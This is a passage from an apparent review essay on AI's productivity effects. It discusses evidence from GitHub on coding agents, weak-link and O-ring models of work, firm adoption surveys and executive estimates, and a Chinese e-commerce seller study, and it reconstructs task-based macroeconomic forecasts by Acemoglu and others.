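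The same subtraction weakens the result for releases much more. Docker users published 12% more releases, and subtracting that would reduce the estimated increase from interactive agents from 20% to about 8% and leave no increase from autocomplete, which was estimated at 10%. Docker probably does make developers more productive, so subtracting its whole estimate is a strict test. Still, the evidence that AI raised commits is considerably stronger than the evidence that it raised releases.

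The release figures also cover only 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users, because the calculation requires at least one release in the weeks before adoption. The smaller sample alone probably doesn't explain the gap between commits and releases, because Demirer and colleagues found the same decline from stage to stage for interactive agents among both more and less active developers.

Demirer and colleagues then examined whether more software was reaching the public. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and a long decline in new apps on Google Play ended. But the total use of each month's new apps, measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months, did not rise in any of these stores. In Apple's store, the share of new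 apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers could not tell whether the additional apps were worse or users simply didn't have time for more apps, in which case even good ones would struggle to find an audience.

The researchers also could not observe quality, except indirectly through ratings and downloads. A release that fixes one bug counts as much as one that took a year. They had no data on software that companies build for their own use, which may be valuable without ever appearing in an app store. The records count output per week, not per hour, so they cannot show whether people who adopted AI also worked longer. METR's much smaller trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, did measure time.

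### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues did not measure the elasticity directly. They inferred it from how quickly the gains shrink between one stage and the next. For this they used only autocomplete, because it helps with writing lines of code and nothing later. They took the 228% gain in lines as given and calculated how much of it should survive at each later stage, using a version of the formula above with unequal weights:

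gain at this stage = [θ × (gain at previous stage)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − θ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Gains here are multiples, so a 228% increase is 3.28. The weight θ measures how much a stage depends on what arrives from the previous stage rather than on people's effort at the stage itself. A lower θ makes the gains shrink faster overall, and a lower σ concentrates the loss in the first step after the code is written.

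The best fit was a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25. With these values, the 228% gain in lines should produce gains of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9% at the five later stages. The measured gains were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10%.

The fit is good, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five results and assumes that both are the same at every stage. Docker users also showed a pattern close to the one for autocomplete, which is another reason for doubt. They wrote 183% more lines, made 23% more commits and published 12% more releases. Perhaps any tool that helps people write code faces the same human limits at later stages. Or lines of code may be a poor measure of work, since one automatically generated file can add thousands of them. In that case the first drop is partly an artefact, and the true elasticity could be higher. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. The evidence supports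 strong complementarity between writing code and the later stages, but not a precise value of 0.25.

By the fitted numbers, releases would rise by only about 9% if AI could write unlimited code but helped with nothing else. Interactive agents were followed by a 20% rise. If the formula is roughly right, the agents must also be helping at later stages. Consistent with this, the formula underpredicts their effect on files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds.

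### When people can move to the slow stage

The 26% limit in the two-stage example assumes that people put no more effort into the second stage than before. Demirer and colleagues make the same assumption and call it a significant simplification. If a developer who spends half the week on each stage can shift time between them, the gains are larger. When AI makes the first stage instant, the developer can spend the whole week on the second, doubling the effort there. Final output rises to 2 × 1.26 = 2.52 times its old level, a gain of 152%, even though the elasticity is still 0.25. If AI instead makes the first stage ten times faster, output roughly doubles. Firms that leave everyone in the same role will therefore get much less from AI than firms that move people to the stage that limits output.

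In an interview for Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer argues that companies should make development teams smaller and put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model this shift of time. As in Kremer's model, the qualities of all tasks multiply, but here a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

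Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. Spending two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Now a machine takes over one task and does it half as well as the worker did, at a quality of 1. The worker can then spend three hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. A manager who looked only at the automated task would have rejected the machine, even though it raises output.

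Gans and Goldfarb draw three conclusions from a model. Firms can't judge automation one task at a time, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others. Adoption can come in jumps, with several tasks automated together, even if the technology improves smoothly. And workers' incomes can rise while a job is only partly automated, because the tasks they still do become more valuable. Estimates that add up the exposure of individual tasks will therefore overstate how many workers AI displaces. These results depend on workers being able to make good use of the time that automation frees. A reviewer with twice as many hours may find more faults, but extra staff time doesn't help a firm that is waiting for a regulator's approval.

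Reorganisation can also be very slow. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how the US telephone company AT&T replaced its operators with automatic switching, a change that took most of a century. Connecting calls was a narrow task, but nearly every other activity in the company depended on how operators did it. Automation began only after AT&T had adapted both the technology and the rest of its business, and at first it was profitable only in larger markets.

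Over longer periods, an economy can also get around a weak link in ways that a single workflow can't. Customers can switch to products that need less of the scarce stage, and new firms can design their work without it. Empiricrafting's *Weak links strong predictions*, the notes to a podcast on Kremer's paper, argues that such substitution and reorganisation matter much more for the economy as a whole than for one production process. That is plausible, so an elasticity estimated from a few months of GitHub records shouldn't be applied to an economy over decades.

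### When AI does the later stages too

Weak links matter less if AI can also review, test and release the code. In the formula, a gain at a late stage passes through fewer human steps, so a modest improvement in reviewing may add more to final output than a huge one in writing. Autonomous agents seem to be starting to take on these later steps. They raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, probably because they prepare pull requests themselves. The adopters in the study started using their tools by December 2025, and models have improved considerably since.

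How much work AI can take over depends on how much a person still has to check. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) describe production as a series of steps that people do by hand, do with AI's help, or leave to AI in unbroken chains. Someone who checks only the end of a chain doesn't have to check each step within it. But the chain has to be reliable, and errors accumulate. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes ten steps without an error 60% of the time. At 99% per step the figure is 90%, and at 99.9% it is 99%. A small improvement on each step can therefore determine whether a firm can delegate the whole sequence.

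Gains may therefore be small for a long time and then arrive quickly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* predicts that the largest returns come only once AI's quality passes a threshold. Disappointing results from today's tools are thus weak evidence about how much people would gain from tools that make a tenth as many mistakes. The paper also finds that the steps people already leave to AI tend to be next to each other, and that AI does less of the work in jobs where the steps it could handle are scattered.

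Automating a whole job removes the weak links inside it. Jones contrasts radiologists with taxi drivers. AI can read scans, but radiologists do more than that, and both their number and their pay have risen since the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. A taxi would no longer need a driver if the car could do everything. But a car that drives itself 95% of the time and may need help at any moment still needs a driver for the whole trip, so nearly all of the labour saving comes with the last 5%. Automating that last part can take a long time. Jones notes that self-driving cars have needed more than 20 years since an early success in 2005.

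Even then, the job is usually one stage of something larger. If AI took over every step up to the release of an app, the app would still need users, who are already scarce, judging by the app stores. Forecasts differ on how soon AI will remove enough weak links to matter for whole economies. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation than even Jones's fastest scenario.

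### Does software engineering show the limits?

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some stages of work will still need humans however capable AI becomes. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in which engineers decide what to build, write it, and then verify it and take responsibility for it. AI has compressed the middle layer. They argue that the outer two depend on a deep understanding of the code, the business and its users, and on people being accountable for the result.

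Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper reporting that developers spend between 9 and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. They also describe recorded sessions with coding agents in which only 44% of the agents' code ended up in what developers committed. Code that developers accepted with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers volunteered to share these records, so they may not be typical. Narayanan and Kapoor's other main evidence is the GitHub study. They compare an eightfold increase in lines of code with a 30% increase in releases, but the eightfold increase is for interactive agents alone, for which the matching increase in releases is 20%.

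Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about jobs. They find that several layoffs that companies or the press had linked to AI had other causes. They also cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, which found that US employment of software engineers was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. This is good evidence against mass replacement so far, but it is not much evidence about productivity. Cheaper software can lead customers to buy more of it, so output per engineer and the number of engineers can rise together, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

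The claim that better AI will make only a small further difference is weaker, because the cited estimates of how much of their time engineers spend coding range from 9% to 61%. If engineers can move their time freely and software needs every stage in fixed proportion, making coding instant would raise output by 10% at the low estimate (1 ÷ 0.91) but by 156% at the high one (1 ÷ 0.39).

They also accept that people will delegate more decisions to AI as it improves, but argue that human judgement will then move to harder decisions, because those that any firm can delegate no longer give one firm an advantage over another. That may keep engineers employed. But if the same number of engineers build more ambitious software, their productivity has risen, even if they spend as much of their time as before deciding what to build.

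Accountability is the stronger part of the argument, since it does not depend on what AI can do. A bank may have to keep a person responsible for its payment system even when AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor see this partly as a choice that societies can make through law and shared norms. But the need for accountability will limit some software much more than other software. They note that people now build one-off tools for themselves that were never worth building before. Someone who writes a small program to sort their own files needs nobody's approval to run it.

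## From saved time to firm results

A faster task adds little to a firm's output when a weak link holds up the rest of the work, when workers spend the saved time on something else, or when the firm uses AI for only a small part of its work. The task argument depends on the assumptions that gains on tasks reach the output of firms and that firms across the economy use AI in this way. Surveys and company records from 2025 and 2026 test both assumptions fairly directly. Most executives who answered these surveys had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity, although some groups of small firms grew considerably after they started using it.

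### From adoption to profit

Suppose a firm with 100 accountants, who each work 40 hours a week, buys all of them licences for an AI tool. That makes the firm an adopter, but only 30 of the accountants use the tool regularly. Those 30 may save no time, because checking the tool's work takes as long as doing it by hand. If they do save two hours each, that is 60 of the firm's 4,000 weekly hours, or 1.5%. Output still doesn't rise if they spend those hours on longer breaks or on polishing reports that clients already found good enough. If the firm does complete 1.5% more accounts, rivals with the same tool may force it to cut its fees by about 1.5%, which leaves revenue per worker unchanged. If fees hold, the licences and training may cost as much as the extra work brings in, so profit doesn't change.

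National productivity depends on output. An accounting firm that does the same work in less time has become more productive even if it has to cut its fees, and its clients benefit. Flat profits therefore don't rule out a productivity gain. Rising revenue doesn't prove one, because a firm can grow by taking customers from a rival.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ more than tenfold, according to *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026). Working with the central banks of the US, UK and Germany and an Australian university, they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in those four countries. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 69% of the firms used AI. They also cite the US Census Bureau's survey, which found that 18% of US businesses used AI in December 2025, and McKinsey's figure of 88% of organisations in 2025. A year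 later the Census figure had reached about a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

Two other counts are close to the Census figure. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) cites Statistics Canada, whose figure for Canadian businesses tripled in two years. *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on research by the JPMorganChase Institute, which looked for payments for AI services in the US bank's transaction data.

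| Source | Businesses covered | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | US businesses | February 2024 | 5% |
| US Census Bureau | US businesses | December 2025 | 18% |
| US Census Bureau | US businesses | late 2026 | about 25% |
| Statistics Canada, cited by Agyekum | Canadian businesses | spring 2024 | 6% |
| Statistics Canada, cited by Agyekum | Canadian businesses | spring 2026 | 19% |
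| JPMorganChase Institute, cited by Lichtenberg | US small businesses that pay for AI | end of 2025 | 18% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | firms in four countries | around the end of 2025 | 69% |
| McKinsey | organisations using AI in at least one business function | 2025 | 88% |

Part of the difference comes from how researchers count firms. Most businesses are very small, and a simple count gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Weighting by employment raised the Census figure for February 2024 from 5% to 9%, because larger firms use AI more.

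Measured adoption also depends on how each source defines use. Statistics Canada counts firms that use AI to produce goods or deliver services, so a firm whose manager only drafts emails with a chatbot may answer no. McKinsey counts any organisation that uses AI in at least one business function. The JPMorganChase figure leaves out firms that use only free tools.

Surveys can also differ in who answers them. Paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents in one case that Yotzov and colleagues cite. Their own respondents are unpaid, and the survey teams in the US and UK recruit them by telephone and check their positions.

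Because of these differences, adoption rates from different surveys can't be combined to show a trend. In the UK, for example, three surveys found rates of 9% for 2023, 25% for 2024 and 49% for 2025. Three organisations ran these surveys and asked different questions, and the 25% refers to firms that had made specific investments in AI.

These figures don't measure how much of a firm's work involves AI, which is what matters for output. More than two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI in a typical week, but use averaged only 1.5 hours. In mid-2026, Federal Reserve staff concluded that adoption was growing rapidly but most US firms used AI either not very intensively or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

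Organisations can also use AI much more without any change in the adoption rate. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. They measured use in output tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates. Total use grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had the product in June 2025, it grew about fourfold, and a survey of adoption would have missed all of that growth. Tokens are a rough measure of work, since a longer answer is not necessarily more useful.

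### Where the saved time goes

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) asked workers about saved time and output separately. They surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. About 52% had used generative AI for work at some point, and 37% had done so in the previous week. Workers reported how AI had changed the hours they needed for each of their main tasks. They also rated their current output volume on a scale where 100 was their output before they used AI.

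Workers who had used AI in the previous week needed 3.8% less working time on average. Across the workforce, including people who don't use AI, the saving was 1.4% (0.374 × 3.8). About half of the users saw almost no change, while a small group saved more than 20%. Among tasks, the largest saving was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis. Of the 156 tasks with enough answers to analyse, ten took longer with AI, mainly those involving physical coordination or customer complaints. These savings are much smaller than those in most experiments, probably because people use AI for only part of their working week.

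People who saved more time did not report producing more. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one). Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics made no difference. By the adjusted estimate, a worker who saved 10% of their time produced between 3% less and 3% more than a similar worker who saved none.

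Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly take the saved time as leisure during the working day. Workers who saved time were more satisfied with their jobs even when their output was flat, which supports this conclusion. Statisticians generally count short rests at work as hours worked. If someone now does 40 hours of work in 38 and rests for the other two, they still count as working 40 hours, so measured productivity stays the same although the worker is better off.

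The correlation doesn't show that AI left output unchanged, though. A worker who writes ten reports in the time that eight used to take has saved no hours, but has produced 25% more. If some workers take the benefit as free time and others as extra output, time saved and extra output can be uncorrelated even while average output rises. Puzzlingly, 36% of users said their output had fallen. About 40% of them said they weren't yet used to the tools, and others may have misunderstood the question. The survey does show that a forecaster can't simply convert saved time into extra output.

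Economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots, using administrative records rather than people's impressions of what AI did for them. According to a summary by Yotzov and colleagues, the effects on earnings and employment were close to zero as of 2024. This is good evidence that chatbots hadn't yet changed pay or jobs much in Denmark, but weaker evidence about output, because wages often respond slowly when workers produce more, and an employer can keep the gain. The data also end before capable agents came into wide use.

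A more recent survey of workers is more favourable. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) describes the European Central Bank's consumer survey of June 2026, in which 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work. Separately, 47% said it improved the quality of their work. Among those whose output had not risen, the most common reason was the extra time they spent reviewing what the AI produced. The percentages show how many people reported gains, not how large the gains were, so they don't contradict the small effects in Korea. People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed.

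### What executives report

Executives see results for the whole firm, which individual workers usually don't. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected sales per employee at their own firm over the previous three years. Of those surveyed, 89% reported no effect, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. Only 69% of the firms used AI, so the 11% that reported an effect on sales per employee represent at most about one in six AI users.

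The same executives expected much more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, with output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%. About half of the predicted gain would come from employing fewer people. US executives predicted a larger productivity gain, averaging 2.25% over three years. That is 0.75 percentage points a year, half of what Goldman Sachs forecast for the US economy.

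Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 US financial executives at about the same time. They asked how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed the firm's revenue and number of employees, and calculated the implied gain in revenue per worker. If AI raised revenue by 0.5% and reduced employment by 0.1%, for example, the implied gain would be about 0.6%.

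The implied gains were well below 1.8%, at about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. *AI, productivity, and work*, a later summary by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, reports an overall figure of about 0.6%, based on a slightly revised sample of 734 executives.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delays before better work brings in more revenue, and improvements in quality that customers don't yet pay for. That is possible, but executives may also overestimate what AI has done. Falling prices could also produce a gap, since a firm that produces more and charges less can end up with the same revenue. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Even the lower figure depends on executives' judgement of how much of the change in revenue was due to AI.

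Revenue per worker can also overstate productivity. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 on AI subscriptions, which bring in $1,000 more revenue. Its revenue per worker has risen, but its contribution to GDP has not, because GDP counts only the value each firm adds to what it buys from others. This matters here because most firms rent AI. Subscriptions, outside services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at firms with 500 or more employees. Extra capital accounted for only about 15% of the implied gain at the firms surveyed, because most of the machines belong to the companies that supply the AI.

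The results of the two surveys are closer than they look. The average gain can be positive even when most firms report none, and the US survey has many respondents from finance and information technology, where gains were larger. Spending at a typical firm was also small. The median firm in the US survey had 118 employees and expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, or roughly $300 per employee. Mean expected investment was $8.3 million because a few very large firms spend far more.

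### Did the gains expected for 2026 arrive?

The US financial executives expected much larger gains in 2026. Calculated from revenue and employment, the gain would triple to about 1.8% for the year. When asked directly about output per worker, they predicted a gain of 3.0%.

The nearest later check comes from the UK, where the Bank of England runs the British part of the four-country survey. In *Half a per cent in three years*, Heaton (2026) summarises the Bank's November 2026 Monetary Policy Report, in which firms on the Bank's panel estimated that AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over the past three years. The Bank converts this to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024 and calls the effect modest. Most of those three years came before 2026, so the average could hide a recent acceleration, but a 1.8% rise in 2026 alone should have made the three-year figure much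 higher than 0.5%. However, British firms may have gained less than American ones.

Profits don't show a jump either. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey reported that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Competition could have led companies to pass some of the benefit on to customers. Still, if productivity had risen sharply in a single year, more companies would probably have reported higher profits, at least for a while. The expected gains had not clearly arrived by late 2026, although complete figures for the year won't be available until 2027.

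### Why better firms make AI look better

Researchers can compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, instead of asking executives for their judgement. But the users were often better firms to begin with. Chatterji and colleagues found that US public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than others. They also spent more on research and development and on sales and administration, relative to their size. In the four-country survey, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI.

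Suppose one firm produces $200,000 per worker and another $150,000. If the first adopts AI and the second doesn't, the adopter is 33% more productive, even if AI has had no effect. Researchers can remove this difference by comparing how each firm's productivity changes after the first adopts AI. But the comparison is still biased if the adopter was already growing faster, or if it adopted AI because it was about to expand. A randomised trial would avoid these problems, but few researchers can assign AI to whole companies at random.

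Forecasts based on early adopters can overstate later gains, even when researchers measure the early gains correctly, because the firms with the most to gain have the strongest reason to adopt first. If the first 20% of firms to adopt gain 5% and the next 20% gain only 2%, a forecast that applies 5% to every firm will be too high. Agyekum proposes testing for such a decline by comparing firms according to the share of their payroll that, before ChatGPT appeared, went to occupations whose tasks AI could do. So far Agyekum has tried the method only on simulated firms, where it detected the decline built into the data, so there is no estimate yet for real firms.

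Bias can also make the effect of AI look too small. Some companies that Chatterji and colleagues classed as non-adopters may use AI from another supplier. If AI works, these companies benefit too, which narrows the difference between the two groups.

### Small firms that grew

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that AI can make a firm grow. It studies a large Chinese e-commerce platform that built AI into the software its sellers already used to run their shops. From April 2024, the system could create and edit product titles, images and videos. From July, it could also produce daily performance reports, compare a seller with competitors, suggest products and suppliers, and help with customer service. After a free month, sellers paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

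The platform's records show which sellers used the AI, how they used it, and their monthly sales between October 2023 and July 2025. The researchers focused on sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000). They matched each adopter with similar sellers that had not adopted the AI, and compared the two groups' changes in sales. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly because the number of orders rose by 47%.

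Because some sellers may have signed up when they already expected a good season, Barwick and colleagues repeated the analysis with instrumental variables. This method uses only the differences in adoption that come from an outside influence, and it assumes that this influence has no other connection to the seller's sales. The results confirmed the main estimate. They depend on that assumption, but are still much stronger evidence than an executive's opinion.

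Adopters' output per hour of work probably rose, because they spent less staff time per order. Higher sales alone wouldn't show this, since much of a product's price goes to whoever made it. The fee was also small. For a seller with monthly sales of 10,000 yuan, a 51.6% increase adds 5,160 yuan, and keeping about 2% of that as profit would cover the fee.

Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI expanded the market and that adopters did not simply take orders from other sellers on the platform. In product categories where buyers and sellers had had the most trouble finding each other, existing firms sold more after the system arrived, and more new firms and products appeared. Some buyers may still have spent less in other shops or on other platforms, so the gain for the Chinese economy could be smaller than the gain on this platform.

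These sellers were also unusually well placed to benefit. Their main difficulty was reaching customers, and the AI helped with that directly. By contrast, a software developer whose AI writes more code still has to find users. The platform had also done the expensive work of building the models, combining data from all its sellers and fitting the tools into existing software. A small manufacturer or a law firm has no such platform, so a 50% increase in its sales would be very surprising.

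The gains were much smaller in a study of US firms. JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026) uses bank transactions from about 124,000 small businesses to compare those that paid for AI regularly with those that only tried it. As Lichtenberg reports, regular users took in about $47,000 more in their first year, or about 4% of their average revenue of $1.2 million the year before. Their expenses rose by about $31,000, and profit as a share of revenue hardly changed.

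Comparing regular users with firms that had also tried AI is better than comparing them with all other firms, because both groups were interested enough to pay for it at least once. But firms also choose whether to keep paying. A growing firm can more easily afford another subscription, and a firm that gets nothing from AI will cancel. The 4% is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate what AI would do for an average small business. The bank's data also cover money but not hours worked, so they can't be used to check whether revenue per hour rose.

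### Which firms gain

In the US data, revenue gains varied clearly with the age of the firm. Firms eight or more years old showed no significant revenue gain at any point over 18 months. Between months 13 and 18, firms aged four to seven years were 7.3% ahead of the comparison group, and firms aged three or less were 6.1% ahead. Chi Mac, one of the researchers, told Lichtenberg that older firms may have established processes that make AI harder to integrate, or may lack the staff and resources to integrate it. Mac calls this a hypothesis because it can't be tested with the data. Young firms differ from old ones in many other ways.

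The evidence is mixed on whether large or small firms gain more from AI. Agyekum cites research by Tania Babina and colleagues, who found that investment in AI raised firms' growth, mostly at larger firms. Executives at large firms also expect more from AI than those at small ones. But on the Chinese platform, the smallest sellers gained most in percentage terms. Barwick and colleagues offer a plausible explanation based on who pays. When each firm has to pay for its own models, data and reorganisation, large firms can spread the cost over more sales. When a supplier takes on that cost, small firms gain more because they lacked more to begin with. Only the Chinese study was designed to isolate the effect of adoption on firms of different sizes after they all received the same tool.

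The evidence for differences between sectors is weaker. Financial executives reported the largest gains in finance and high-skill services, where they expected more than 2% in 2026. That fits the experiments, which found large time savings in writing and programming. But these are the executives' own estimates, and firms in these sectors also invest more in AI, so the survey can't show whether a construction company that invested as much would gain less.

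Firms seem to gain more when they use AI to sell something new or reach more customers than when they use it only to cut costs. In the US survey, the firms with the largest implied gains tended to be those that had invested to improve their products or serve customers better. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect how Baslandze and colleagues calculate the gain. If AI lets a firm spend less on outside suppliers, its profit rises, but its revenue and employment may stay the same, so the saving isn't counted. The Chinese study gives firmer support. Adopters reached more customers and updated their product lines faster, and their sales rose. But the researchers identified only the effect of adopting the whole system, not the effect of each use.

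The effect of training is harder to judge. Among US firms that hadn't invested in AI by the end of 2025, 36% said their workers weren't trained to use it, and 42% considered the technology too immature. Lack of training may therefore delay adoption, but this doesn't show that firms gain more from AI when they train their workers. Even if firms that train do gain more, training might not be the reason, because well-run firms are likely both to train their staff and to use AI well.

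The case for redesigning work is similar. Suh and Oh argue that firms will have to reorganise so that workers have a reason to turn saved time into more output. According to EconoTimes, European Central Bank researchers also expect the effect on businesses to depend partly on whether firms reorganise around AI. This fits the Korean results, the weak performance of older US firms, and the models of weak links, in which a firm gains more when it moves people to the slowest stage. But none of these studies compares similar firms that did and did not redesign their work after adopting AI, so there is no causal estimate of how much redesign adds.

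## Adding up task savings into a forecast for the economy

Surveys and company records cover only what AI has done so far at the firms that took part. To predict its effect on a whole economy, many forecasters start with individual tasks. They estimate how much of the economy's work AI will affect and how much it will save on that work, then multiply the two. Forecasters who use nearly the same formula have reached answers that differ tenfold, so they disagree mostly about the estimates that go into it.

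### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. By Hulten's theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate TFP by the gain times that activity's share of GDP. With many activities, the contributions add up:

TFP growth = sum over all activities of (share of GDP × productivity gain)

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% more productive, TFP rises by 0.2%.

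Shares of GDP are the right weights because, in competitive markets, firms spend on each activity until the last dollar adds a dollar's worth of output. A 1% gain in an activity is therefore worth 1% of what the economy spends on it. Firms will also move some workers to other activities after the gain, but for a small change this adds almost nothing to output, because a worker already added about as much value in one activity as in another.

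Either step can fail. After a large gain, moving workers can matter a great deal, and the shares of GDP change too. A firm with few competitors may keep output low to keep its price high, so an extra worker there adds more than one elsewhere. The economy therefore gains more than the theorem implies if AI draws workers towards such firms, and less if it drives them away. The theorem also takes total hours of work as given, so the gain is smaller if people who lose work to AI don't find other work.

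### Rebuilding the lowest forecast

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) sets out every step of the calculation, so the estimate is easy to reproduce and criticise.

The forecast starts with the share of work that is exposed to AI. Eloundou and colleagues took descriptions of 19,265 work tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and had GPT-4 judge how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed if its score is above 50%, weights each occupation by its total wages, and estimates that 20% of the economy's work is exposed.

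Some exposed tasks may still be cheaper for people to do. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision (AI that interprets images) within ten years. Acemoglu applied this figure to all kinds of AI because no better one was available. By this estimate, the tasks that firms could profitably automate account for 4.6% of GDP (0.20 × 0.23).

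For the saving on each task, Acemoglu averages the 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14% from the customer support study, which gives 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up only 53.5% of the costs of exposed work, so total costs fall by 14.4%. The whole calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years. If the capital stock grows in step, GDP rises by 1.16%. (The rough conversion at the start gave 1% because it put capital's share of income at one third, whereas Acemoglu uses 43%.) If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation, GDP rises by up to 1.56%, but the additional investment comes out of what people could otherwise have consumed.

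Modest changes to the inputs still leave the forecast gain below 1%. Including the large time saving from Peng and colleagues' programming experiment raises the gain to 0.89%. Raising the profitable share to 30%, to allow for rapidly falling costs, gives about 0.9%.

### The same steps for the other forecasts

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and got a central estimate of 0.68 points a year, about ten times his. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with Acemoglu's and a third group's. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths to 2030 without predicting which will happen.

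Arnon applies the formula in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania.

| Forecast or scenario | Work exposed | Share of it profitable or in use | Saving in labour cost | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
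| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising later | 25%, rising to 40% | not given | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel, central | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

(Korinek and colleagues state savings as logarithms, which the table converts to percentages. Multiplying the percentages therefore gives less than their totals, by about a tenth in the modest scenario and a quarter in the extreme one.)

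Exposure explains more of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's than any other input. Replacing Acemoglu's exposure figure alone with their 60% gives a gain of 2.0%. Replacing only the profitable share gives 1.4%, and replacing only the saving gives 1.0%. No single change produces a large forecast, but the inputs are multiplied together, so the differences compound. By varying the inputs, Aghion and Bunel get forecasts from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

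Arnon's exposure figure is double Acemoglu's, even though both come from the same scores. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories. The middle one covered tasks where AI could do 50 to 90% of the work, and they scored it 0.5 for convenience. Arnon argues that Acemoglu read this score as "50% of the work" and so excluded the category. If Arnon is right about the definitions, which seems likely, Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could do at least 90% of the work. Correcting this alone would raise his estimate of the ten-year gain from 0.66% to about 1.3%.

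Arnon also projects when the gains will arrive, and assumes that AI will spread like earlier technologies such as the personal computer. Ten years after those technologies reached the mass market, 40 to 50% of workers were using them, and adoption then slowed. On this assumption, Arnon projects that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and a peak of about 0.2 in 2032, after which few profitable uses will remain to adopt. Output would be 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Nearly all of this gain is a rise in the level of output, and growth then returns almost to its old rate.

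### What a 16% gain would take

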